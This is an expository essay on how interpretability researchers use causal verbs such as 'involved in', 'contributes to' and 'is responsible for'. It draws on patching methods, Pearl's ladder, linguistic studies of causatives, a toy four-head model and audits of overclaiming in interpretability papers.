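# Causal verbs in mechanistic interpretability: what "is involved in", "contributes to", "is responsible for" and "implements" claim, and how to make such claims testable

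## Circuit claims and the experiments behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of a trained neural network, most often a language model, by working out what its internal parts do, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Researchers describe their findings with ordinary causal verbs, saying that a part "is involved in" a task, "contributes to" an answer, "is responsible for" a behaviour or "implements" an algorithm. Some of these verbs could be true of nearly any part of a network, while others are used to make claims that one experiment could overturn. Telling which is which takes some knowledge of the experiments.

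Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's name to the causal mechanism, a function that turns some variables of a system (the causes) into others (the effects). In that narrow sense, every mechanistic result is a causal claim. They also describe how "mechanistic" came to cover any inspection of a model's internals, and treat this as one example of imprecise language in the field.

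### Components, behaviours and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately.

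Single parts are worth studying because of how they combine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each part takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it, which researchers call "writing". The final state of the stream is therefore the starting representation of the text plus everything the parts have written, so one can ask how much a particular head wrote towards a particular answer. The sum is not quite exact, because the network also rescales the stream, but for a fixed input the rescaling multiplies every contribution by nearly the same factor.

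A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene separately, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). A behaviour is what the network does on a stated set of inputs, as measured by a stated metric. A standard example is indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The team generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John").

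Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The same behaviour therefore looks nearly perfect or middling depending on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most because it cancels out whatever raises both names equally and because components' contributions to it roughly add up. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the probability beforehand. But the logit difference can also rise when an intervention only lowers the wrong name's logit, so they advise checking the two logits individually.

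A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. Wang's team found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary sentences. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others make the "name mover heads" attend less to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

Definitions of "circuit" already use three of these verbs. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network "responsible for some behavior". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say that circuits "implement" the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit's members "jointly contribute to" it. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A head that adds slightly to the score contributes to the behaviour, though few people would call it responsible. A set of heads could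 also produce nearly all of a behaviour without its steps matching the algorithm that a researcher has in mind.

### Ablation and activation patching

Testing any of these claims requires changing something inside the network, because watching it run does not settle them. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations, but even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

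The simplest change is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output to remove the information it carries. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and suggested this was because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, so zeros remove more than the information under study. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes what varies within the set and keeps what is constant. For example, one name occurs twice in every Mary-and-John sentence, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. The team instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one particular other input.

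Resample ablation is a case of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. The clean run uses the original input, say "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted run uses a changed input that lacks the information the task needs, say "The Louvre is in". In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and in denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores it.

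The two directions also have different baselines, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out: a noising result is a change from the clean run, a denoising result a change from the corrupted one. To make results comparable, researchers usually divide by the gap between the two runs. With LD for the logit difference, the effect size is

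$$\text{noising: } \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \qquad \text{denoising: } \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it completely broke the behaviour (noising) or completely restored it (denoising).

The choice of corrupted input determines what a patch can reveal. If the researcher replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre, patching identifies components that process the landmark. If the corrupted input is the same sentence in Italian, patching identifies components that process the language, but it may miss those that retrieve the Colosseum's location, because they do the same work in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result concerns the difference between the two prompts, and only for the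 kind of prompts tested.

They also describe noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of which are sufficient to restore it. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models (models that score the outputs of other models), still uses this shorthand. Its table of patching modes labels noising "necessity", denoising "sufficiency", and zero ablation the more modest "component-removal effect". Each one-word label stands for a single comparison under a single corruption, and noising and denoising need not identify the same components.

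### Pearl's three rungs

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, as when a symptom points to a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if we act, such as whether taking an aspirin will stop my headache. Counterfactuals concern how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Answers at a higher level also settle questions at lower levels, but evidence from a lower level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher one.

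*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to neural networks, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe can predict from some layer whether the model will refuse, this association supports "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "this layer computes refusal". Changing the layer's activations is an intervention. If it changes how often the model refuses, it supports a claim about the effect of that change on the tested prompts. It does not show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model. The third rung concerns what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it actually complied.

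Ablation and patching experiments sit mostly on the second rung of Pearl's ladder, which covers interventions. The third rung covers counterfactuals. Pearl separates it from experiments because nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt as often as she likes, but Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also requires a decision about what to hold fixed. If other heads change their output when one head is removed, then "what would have happened without this head" has one answer when the other heads are free to react and another when the researcher freezes them. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend stating three things with every claim: the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question; the class of interventions the claim refers to; and the equivalence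 class, which is the set of rival explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

### What "head H is involved in task T" leaves open

Take a sentence of the plainest kind, "head H is involved in task T", and try to work out what somebody measured.

The claim specifies neither the inputs nor the metric. "T" might mean sentences from 15 templates or any English text with two names in it, and a result for the first does not automatically hold for the second. The choice of metric can also change which parts look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL on factual recall, five layers at a time, and scored the same experiment by probability and by logit difference. Their ratio for the importance of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.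 With another corruption method, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

The sentence also doesn't specify an intervention. Suppose H only signals that some name has occurred twice. If the corrupted sentence replaces "Mary" and "John" with two other names but keeps the repetition, patching H should change nothing, since its signal is the same in both runs. If the corrupted sentence has three different names instead, the behaviour may collapse. Path patching, which lets the patched value reach just one later component, could give a different number again.

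An effect is a change relative to a baseline, which might be the intact model, the corrupted run, or a model from which the researcher has already removed other heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover heads" that do not normally copy the name to the output but start doing so once the researcher removes the regular name movers. Whether a backup head is involved in the task therefore depends on whether the regular ones are still there.

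The claim still needs an effect size and a threshold for counting a head as involved. H might account for most of the logit difference or for a hundredth of it. Most behaviours depend on a few components with large effects and many with small ones, so without a threshold we can't say which heads are involved.

A verb is noncommittal when it leaves so many of these points open that few results would contradict it. On its weakest reading, "is involved in" comes close to a test for causation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward. Under that test, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. One intervention that changes the metric is enough to confirm such a claim. To refute it, a researcher would have to show that no intervention on H changes the metric at all on any relevant input, and it would be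 surprising if that were true of many heads in a trained network.

A noncommittal verb such as "is involved in" differs from a hedge. A hedge shows how sure the researcher is of a claim, whereas a noncommittal verb leaves the claim itself unclear. "H probably accounts for more than a quarter of the logit difference on these prompts when we replace its output with its mean" is hedged, but a measured share of 5% would still count against it. The same result would not count against "H is definitely involved in T", which has no hedge. Heimersheim and Nanda write of parts "involved in the task" when they describe exploratory patching, where a researcher sweeps through the model one component at a time in search of leads. The phrase is reasonable for a list of leads but too vague for reporting a finding.

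### A model with four heads

The verbs can be compared on the same numbers in a small invented model. It has four attention heads, A, B, C and D, and one behaviour, and its logit difference is the sum of what the four heads write. That sum is 4.0 on the clean input. On the corrupted input, every head writes 0. Silencing a head means setting what it writes to 0, which is also its value on the corrupted input, so zero ablation and resample ablation are equivalent here.

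| Head | Clean input | Clean input, A silenced | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The outputs of A, C and D do not depend on one another. B writes 2.4 only when the input is clean and an experimenter has silenced A, and silencing B as well returns its output to 0. Copying one head's clean value into the corrupted run leaves the other three at 0. The behaviour counts as present when the logit difference is at least 2.0. This cut-off is stipulated, and a different one would change some of the verdicts.

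B is modeled on the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The size of its effect is also plausible, since B compensates for 0.8 of A's lost effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect. Real networks are more complicated in most other ways, with hundreds of heads, perceptrons in between and contributions that only roughly add up.

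## How readers understand causal verbs

Interpretability researchers take their causal verbs from ordinary English, and readers interpret them as they would in ordinary English. Linguists and psychologists study how people understand these verbs by asking when they accept a sentence such as "the storm caused the flood". Many of their answers are based on necessity and sufficiency, which interpretability researchers also use to describe noising and denoising.

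### "Cause" and "make"

In *Causal necessity, causal sufficiency, and the implications of causative verbs*, Lauer and Nadathur (2019) argue that "cause" expresses necessity, meaning that the effect was not possible without the cause, and that "make" expresses sufficiency, meaning that once the cause had occurred the effect was inevitable. They reject the view that all causal verbs share one core meaning, roughly "bring about", and differ only in the details each verb adds.

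Their definitions start from a set of causal laws and a background situation, which is a list of facts already settled. One applies the laws to the facts repeatedly until nothing new follows. A cause C is causally sufficient for an effect E if the background alone does not lead to E but the background plus C does. C is causally necessary for E if the background alone does not lead to E, some way of filling in the open facts alongside C does, and every way of getting to E includes C.

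Suppose an electric company restores power to a line that runs through a dry field, and the field burns. A live line starts a fire only if it has fallen onto the grass, and nobody knows whether it had. Restoring the power was necessary but not, on the known facts, sufficient. Lauer and Nadathur accept "restoring power caused the field to catch fire" but find "restoring power made the field catch fire" odd. If a witness then reports that the line was already down, we take that fact as given and both sentences become acceptable. Whether the same act counts as sufficient therefore depends on which facts we take as given.

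Their example of the opposite case is less convincing. Lia cycles to work unless the forecast is for rain or her friend Ava has borrowed the bike to train. One day, both are true. Lauer and Nadathur accept the sentence saying that Ava's training "made" Lia take the bus, but reject the one saying that it "caused" her to. But Lia would have taken the bus even if Ava hadn't borrowed the bike, so some speakers may reject both sentences. Lauer and Nadathur rely on their own judgements, whereas Cao, White and Lassiter, in *Cause, make, and force as graded causatives*, asked experimental participants to judge whether "caused", "made" and "forced" suited sequences of moves in tic-tac-toe. Their results support the view that the three verbs differ in meaning.

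*Direct Causation* objects instead that a single condition is not sufficient for an effect, because conditions are individually necessary and sufficient only as a set. Lauer and Nadathur can reply that they treat the other conditions as background, but then nobody can check a claim of sufficiency until someone specifies that background. Attention heads likewise depend on the layers that feed them, so "this head is sufficient" always means "this head is sufficient while these other parts run in this way".

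Head A in the four-head model is a hard case for these definitions. When A is intact, the behaviour is guaranteed, because A's 3.0 alone exceeds the cut-off of 2.0. But when A is silenced, B compensates and the logit difference falls only to 3.4, so the behaviour still occurs. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary. On Lauer and Nadathur's account, we should say that A "made" the model prefer the right answer but not that A "caused" it to, even though A wrote three quarters of the score.

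Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, yet people still regard her throw as the cause. Lauer and Nadathur are aware of this problem and leave open whether a philosophical definition of "actual cause" would suit the verb better than their own definition of necessity.

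### "Caused", "enabled" and "affected"

Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, build pre-emption into their definitions. They work with animations of billiard balls, in which ball A does something and ball B goes through a gate. Their model asks three questions about ball A:

- Whether-causation (W): if we removed ball A, would ball B have missed the gate? The model runs many slightly noisy simulations and takes the share in which the outcome changes.
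- How-causation (H): if we nudged ball A's starting position, would ball B pass through the gate at a slightly different time or place?
- Sufficient-causation (S): if we first removed the other potential causes, would ball A then be a whether-cause? The events that make it one must also have happened in reality, which rules out a ball that was only waiting its turn.

The verbs are logical combinations of the answers:

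$$\text{affected} = W \lor H \lor S \qquad \text{enabled} = W \lor S \qquad \text{caused} = H \land (W \lor S)$$

If ball A strikes a stationary ball B and sends it through the gate, "caused", "enabled" and "affected" are all true. If ball A only knocks a box out of ball B's way, it enabled the outcome but did not cause it, because nudging A would leave B's path unchanged. If ball B was already heading for the gate and ball A sped it up, A only affected the outcome. "Caused" fits better if ball A was moving at the start and no other candidate cause touched ball B, though neither condition is strictly required. The second condition reflects an ambiguity in "A caused B", which can mean that A was *a* cause or *the* cause.

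We can ask these questions about the four heads if we leave out the two conditions about motion and contact and use silencing both to remove a head and to test for how-causation.

| Head | Logit difference with the head silenced | W | H | S | Strongest true verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | no | yes | yes | "caused" |
| B | 4.0 | no | no | no | "made no difference" |
| C | 3.9 | no | yes | no | "affected" |
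| D | 3.1 | no | yes | no | "affected" |

A passes the sufficiency test because, with B removed, silencing A drops the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, below the cut-off. B fails it because the 2.4 that B could have written never appeared in the actual run. So Beller and Gerstenberg's definitions allow "A caused the behaviour" where Lauer and Nadathur's do not. Beller and Gerstenberg also review two older psychological theories that give "cause" other meanings. In one, a cause must be sufficient but need not be necessary; in the other, it must be both. Because specialists do not agree on what "cause" means, a writer cannot rely on "head A causes the behaviour" to make readers think of one particular experiment.

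C and D get the same verb although D's effect is nine times as large. None of these definitions includes a magnitude, so a circuit researcher cannot use them to decide how large an effect "affects" or "contributes to" should indicate. Two verbs that look like opposites also both apply to D, because it "affected" the logit difference but "made no difference" to whether the behaviour was present. In Beller and Gerstenberg's model, speakers can say "made no difference" some of the time in cases like this. A claim about a head can therefore change from true to false when the metric changes from a score to a pass mark, even if the verb stays the same.

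If the definitions are right, "caused" implies "enabled" and "enabled" implies "affected". To test this, Beller and Gerstenberg asked people to rate sentences that assert one verb and deny another, on a scale from 1 (definitely not acceptable) to 7. They analysed ratings from 53 participants, using ten sentence frames in which all three verbs sound natural. Sentences like "The sunny weather caused the tree's growth, but it didn't affect it", which should be contradictory under the definitions, averaged 2.81, while those of the form "affected it but didn't cause it" averaged 5.15. Similarly, "caused it but didn't enable it" averaged 2.98, against 4.75 for "enabled it but didn't cause it". This counts against the earlier theories, under which causing and enabling exclude each other, so people should accept sentences that assert one and deny the other.

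The evidence for the step from "affected" to "enabled" is weaker. Participants should have found "affected it but didn't enable it" acceptable, but its average rating was only 3.98, about the middle of the scale. A noticeable minority also showed the opposite pattern, accepting sentences that most participants rejected. Beller and Gerstenberg suggest that these people may understand the verbs differently. The ordering therefore holds for most readers, but writers can't assume that every reader shares it.

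### Enabling something that never happens

In *A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models*, Cao, Geiger and colleagues study sentences in which something causes, enables or prevents an action by an agent with beliefs and preferences. A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others, and an intervention replaces one of those rules with a fixed value.

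On their definition, an event enables an agent to do something if the event happened, the agent was able to do it, and the agent would have been unable to do it had the event gone differently. An event prevents an agent from doing something if the event happened and the agent was unable to do it, but would have been able to had the event gone differently. Neither definition includes what the agent would have chosen. For an event to cause an outcome, both must happen, and the event must affect the outcome through the agent's actions. If we change the event, the actions and the outcome change too, but if we then restore the original actions, the original outcome returns. Denoising has the same form, except that it restores a component's clean activation instead of the agent's original actions.

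Cao and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded 8 who failed attention checks. The rest watched seven short videos of a farmer standing between an apple and a banana, with a wizard who could place or remove a rock on the way to the apple. They then judged whether sentences using four of the study's nine verbs were accurate. In one video, the wizard removes the rock and the farmer goes for the banana anyway. Many participants still accepted that the rock's disappearance enabled him to reach the apple. Many also accepted that a rock prevented him from reaching the apple when he clearly wanted the banana.

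So a reader may take "this head enables the model to name the city" to mean only that the model could name it, and may not expect accuracy to drop when the head is ablated. Cao and colleagues' definition does not transfer to heads, because it requires an agent with several possible actions and excludes purely physical events. Beller and Gerstenberg's version of "enabled", in which the outcome did occur, fits networks better. Writers who use the verb should say which meaning they intend.

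The videos also show a general limit of such definitions. Almost nobody accepted the matching verbs when a definition was false of a video, and people accepted them often, but far from always, when it was true. The definitions seem to capture conditions that a causal verb requires, but something else determines whether people find the verb a good description.

### What a listener infers from a weak verb

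How a listener understands a word depends partly on what the speaker could have said instead. "Some of the cups have soda in them" is true even if all of them do. But a listener will usually conclude that not all of them do, because a helpful speaker who knew that all of them did would have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. Beller and Gerstenberg argue that "affected", "enabled" and "caused" form a scale of the same kind.

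They model it in two steps. First they imagine a literal listener, who hears a sentence and treats every scene in which it is true as equally likely, and then a speaker, who prefers words that would lead this listener to the right scene. The speaker's probabilities for four of their scenes are below. In the fourth scene, ball A plays no part in ball B's passage.

| Expression | A launches B | A clears B's path | A speeds B up | A plays no part |
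|---|---|---|---|---|
| "caused" | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "enabled" | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "affected" | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "made no difference" | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A listener who understands how this speaker chooses verbs can rescale a verb's row to add up to 1, which gives the probability of each scene. On hearing "affected", the literal listener assigns 33% probability to the scene in which A launches B. The listener who takes the speaker's choice into account assigns it about 15%, and considers the scene in which A only speeds B up more likely than the other two together. "Affected" is still true of the launch, but this listener would be surprised to hear the speaker use it there.

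A speaker should be able to cancel this implicature, like others. "The dry weather enabled the wild fire, in fact it caused it" should sound natural, while the reverse order should sound redundant. Beller and Gerstenberg tested such pairs and report that people's inferences follow the scale. In further experiments with the animations, participants either chose a description or used one to infer what had happened. The full model fitted their answers better than a version without this reasoning about speakers.

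By the same logic, someone who reads that a head "is involved in" a task could reasonably conclude that the researchers had grounds to doubt anything stronger. But this follows only if the writer knew whether the stronger claim was true and was free to make it. Beller and Gerstenberg take a related point from the linguist James McCawley. If a gunsmith botches a repair and the sheriff's gun then fails in a duel, we say that the gunsmith "caused the sheriff to die". Because the speaker avoided "killed", listeners infer that the gunsmith's role was indirect. They draw no such inference from "Bill caused Mary to laugh", since English has no single verb that the speaker could have used instead.

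A researcher who has only run an exploratory sweep doesn't know whether the stronger claim is true. They write "is involved in" because they haven't run the experiment that would test it, but a reader may think they found a weak result, since researchers use the same verb for both.

### When a field avoids the word "cause"

Many medical researchers learn to write that an exposure "is associated with" an outcome unless they have run a randomised trial, and some medical journals forbid causal language for other designs. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) studied how this works in practice in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*. They screened 5,507 articles from 18 prominent journals and reviewed 1,170 that were not randomised trials, 65 from each journal. For each article, reviewers found the sentence in the abstract that linked exposure to outcome and rated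 how strongly it implied causation.

"Associate" was the linking word in 45.7% of the abstracts. The next most common was "increase", at 6.1%, while "cause" was used in 0.8%. Yet the reviewers rated 51.9% of the linking sentences as moderately or strongly causal and saw no causal implication in only 13.8%. When 47 reviewers rated words on their own, 26 read at least some causation into "associate". Reviewers found some causal implication in 78.6% of the sentences that used it as the linking word.

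The scale of verbs would lead us to expect nearly the opposite. If choosing a weak word implied that the strong one was false, "associated" should make readers less likely to infer causation. McCawley's point about alternatives explains why this doesn't happen. When everyone knows that authors may not write "causes", readers can no longer infer anything from its absence. Haber and colleagues similarly suggest that the rule of "just say association" has led many researchers to stop believing that the word means only association. If interpretability reviewers demanded "is involved in" wherever authors now write "is responsible for", readers would probably adjust in the same way and give the weaker phrase the stronger meaning.

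Their ranking of 67 words by causal strength includes several that circuit researchers use. "Cause" is first and is the only word on which the reviewers nearly agreed. "Affect" is third, "contribute" 20th, "role" 31st, "link" 48th and "associate" 58th. "Affect" ranks high here but is the weakest of the causal verbs that Beller and Gerstenberg study, because the two studies measured different things. Haber's reviewers judged whether a word implies causation at all, and "affect" clearly does. Beller and Gerstenberg looked at how much a word conveys about the kind of causation, and "affect" conveys very little. "Contributes to" is probably similar, in that most readers will take it as causal but can't tell from it how much the component contributes.

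The reviewers often disagreed, even though each had an hour of instruction, training articles and a running discussion of hard cases. Two people rating the same linking sentence on the four-point scale gave the same score 35.1% of the time and differed by two or three points 23.7% of the time. Most of the reviewers were epidemiologists, and Haber and colleagues expect that they joined partly out of an interest in causal language, so the exact percentages may not hold for machine-learning researchers. But readers with no guidance probably wouldn't agree more closely.

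About a third of the abstracts also recommended some action, and in 44.5% of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence did. An author can write that a treatment "is associated with" longer survival and then advise doctors to prescribe it, which only makes sense if the treatment works. An interpretability paper could similarly report that a direction in activation space "is related to" deception and then propose deleting that direction to make the model honest.

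The medical debate is largely about whether a study without random assignment can support any causal claim. A researcher who has patched a head has intervened on it, so she is closer to someone running a trial and has little reason to use only "associated". But running a trial doesn't seem to make researchers choose clearer verbs. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in the 105 randomised trials that Haber and colleagues reviewed for comparison, so readers could learn little from the verb about which kind of study they were reading.

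For these reasons Haber and colleagues would rather have authors state the estimand, and say outright when it is causal, than police their words. Joshi and colleagues also ask for the estimand to be stated in interpretability claims. For head A, the statement could read: "Silencing A on the clean input lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.4, with the other heads free to respond." Two readers would still disagree about whether A causes the behaviour if one thinks "cause" requires necessity and the other thinks it requires only sufficiency, but they would agree on what happened to the model.

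## What audits of interpretability papers found

Two audits from 2026 examined causal claims in interpretability papers, roughly as Haber and colleagues had done for medical papers. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the experiments behind them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion from an experiment. Both papers argue for new reporting standards and use their audits as evidence that the field needs them.

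### Scoring verbs against methods

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers that appeared between 2021 and 2026, and placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice. The method rung is the highest rung that the experiment can support, and the claim rung is the one that the wording suggests. If the claim rung is higher, the difference between them is the claim's gap. This is a shortened version of their codebook:

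| Rung | Methods | Verbs and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (association) | probing, inspecting attention patterns, recording which features are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2 (intervention) | ablation, activation patching, steering (adding a direction to the activations) | "causally affects", "influences", "mediates", "enables", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 (counterfactual) | causal scrubbing (a test of whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behaviour), necessity tests, uniqueness proofs | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "performs", "controls", "is responsible for", "underlies", "the circuit" |

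Suppose a researcher trains a probe that can tell from a layer's activations whether a noun is plural. There is no gap between her claim and her evidence if she writes that grammatical number "is decodable from" the layer, but there is a gap of two rungs if she writes that the layer "encodes" it. If she patches a head, she can write that it "mediates" the answer without a gap, while "is responsible for" leaves a gap of one rung.

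In 99 of 185 claims (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%), the wording was on a higher rung than the method. (One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method rung.) The gap was one rung in 76 of the 99, typically because a paper described a patching result in third-rung vocabulary, and two rungs in the other 23. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%, though the sample contained only seven applied papers. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

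Some of these gaps may come from habit. "The circuit" can mean the circuit that the authors found, without implying that it is the only one. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 gaps that depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%.

They also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". This is reasonable if the question is what the verb asserts, and it probably made little difference, since the annotator noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims. But the same policy means that a paper is marked as having a gap if its abstract says "the circuit", even if its discussion section says that other circuits may exist.

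Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. Their examples of elevated wording include a paper in their sample that describes itself as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, although several groups have independently replicated its findings. Judging whether results are reliable requires checking them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an AI evaluator to run the code from interpretability research, some of it done by AI agents and some by people. More than 90% of the research tasks had at least one reproducibility failure, but many of these were errors in loading a model or setting up the software, so this figure is not a count of false claims either.

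### How consistent the scores are

Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, picked out the claims and scored them. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and the errors in the rest mostly concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then independently scored all 186 claims using the same codebook and worked examples.

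Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had decided in advance that it should exceed 0.6. It was 0.66 for the method rung but 0.56 for the claim rung. All seven annotating models chose the same method rung for 69.9% of the claims and the same claim rung for only 34.4%, even though they were all given the same list of verbs.

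Raters seem to agree more easily on what researchers did than on whether the researchers described it properly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports the same pattern among raters of papers on AI evaluation, who reliably identified which agreement statistic a paper had used but agreed much less on whether using it was a mistake.

The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% when DeepSeek V3 scored them to 65.6% when Mistral Large did. Opus 4.5 produced the headline figure of 53.5% in an interactive session with human oversight, but gave 41.9% when it worked from a single fixed prompt. The lower figure falls outside the confidence interval of 44% to 63% because the interval reflects only chance variation in which papers were sampled, not uncertainty in the scoring. Joshi and colleagues call 47–54% the robust range, but between a third and two thirds is a safer summary.

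The paper also classifies some expressions inconsistently. Its codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. If the checklist is right, a probing result reported with "encodes" has no gap instead of a two-rung gap. Such claims are the typical two-rung case, and without the 23 two-rung gaps the overall rate would be 41%.

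"Mediates" is on rung 2, but the claim that a circuit is "a key mediator" is elsewhere placed on rung 3. In an interchange intervention, a researcher gives part of a network the value it takes on another input. The codebook lists these interventions on rung 2, but the checklist lists them on rung 3.

The codebook places "the circuit" on rung 3 because the phrase suggests that no other circuit would do. But in a different appendix, Joshi and colleagues say that going from finding one circuit to calling it unique is not a mismatch between rungs, because evidence on the right rung can still fail to rule out alternatives. By that account, a patching paper that refers to "the circuit" may be overclaiming, but not because of a gap between rungs.

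The choice of papers and claims adds further uncertainty. The team selected papers to cover the main methods rather than at random, so a sample with fewer circuit-discovery papers might have had a lower overall rate. And because every model received the same 186 claims, the agreement figures don't measure whether a different annotator would have picked the same sentences. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of technical reports on open-weight language models, has a stronger design in both respects. Its 40 reports are a random sample from 64 eligible ones, stratified by year, and two models from different companies listed the claims separately. When the lists were matched by wording and page, 51 claims appeared on both.

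### What a rung leaves out

The codebook's list of verbs does not include "is involved in", "contributes to" or "implements". An annotator would probably put "is involved in" on rung 1 or rung 2, in which case no patching result reported with that phrase could have a gap. The gap measures overstatement but cannot detect vagueness, so authors could lower the measured rate by replacing "is responsible for" with "is involved in" throughout, even though this would make their claims harder to refute.

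The ladder also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the four-head model, "C influences the answer" and "D influences the answer" are both second-rung claims with second-rung evidence, so neither has a gap, however much their effects differ. "A is responsible for the answer" and "C is responsible for the answer" would each have a gap of one, although A writes 3.0 and C writes 0.1. Most people would object far more strongly to the claim about C because C writes so much less.

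Pearl's ladder is not at fault here, because whether an intervention changes the output and by how much are both questions about intervention. Moving "contributes to" to another rung would therefore not clarify the size of the effect.

The method rung also doesn't show whether an experiment was a good one. Any ablation counts as second-rung evidence, even if it removed more than the component under study. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an audit that checked for this problem in research on tabular data. It covered 25 published comparisons in which researchers had altered or removed information about meaning. In 18 of them, the researchers claimed that this information improved predictions. Supporting that claim required removing the information and leaving everything else unchanged. All 18 comparisons would have had the same method rung, but only one clearly met this requirement. Eleven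 clearly did not, and the published descriptions of the other six were too thin to tell.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu discuss a problem that can remain even when the rung is right. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. Suppose economists compare the average wages of people who took a training course with those of people who didn't. They can calculate the difference from the data, but it equals the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned the same without the course. That would be false if more ambitious people were more likely to enrol. Economists are expected to state such assumptions so that others can dispute them.

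For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

- Circuit completeness: the components under study account for all the causal pathways to the behaviour.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant.
- Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the property that the researchers want to explain.

Head A is an example of pathway exclusivity failing. A writes 3.0, but silencing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, because B then switches on. The measurement is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that A accounts for 0.6 of the score in the intact model.

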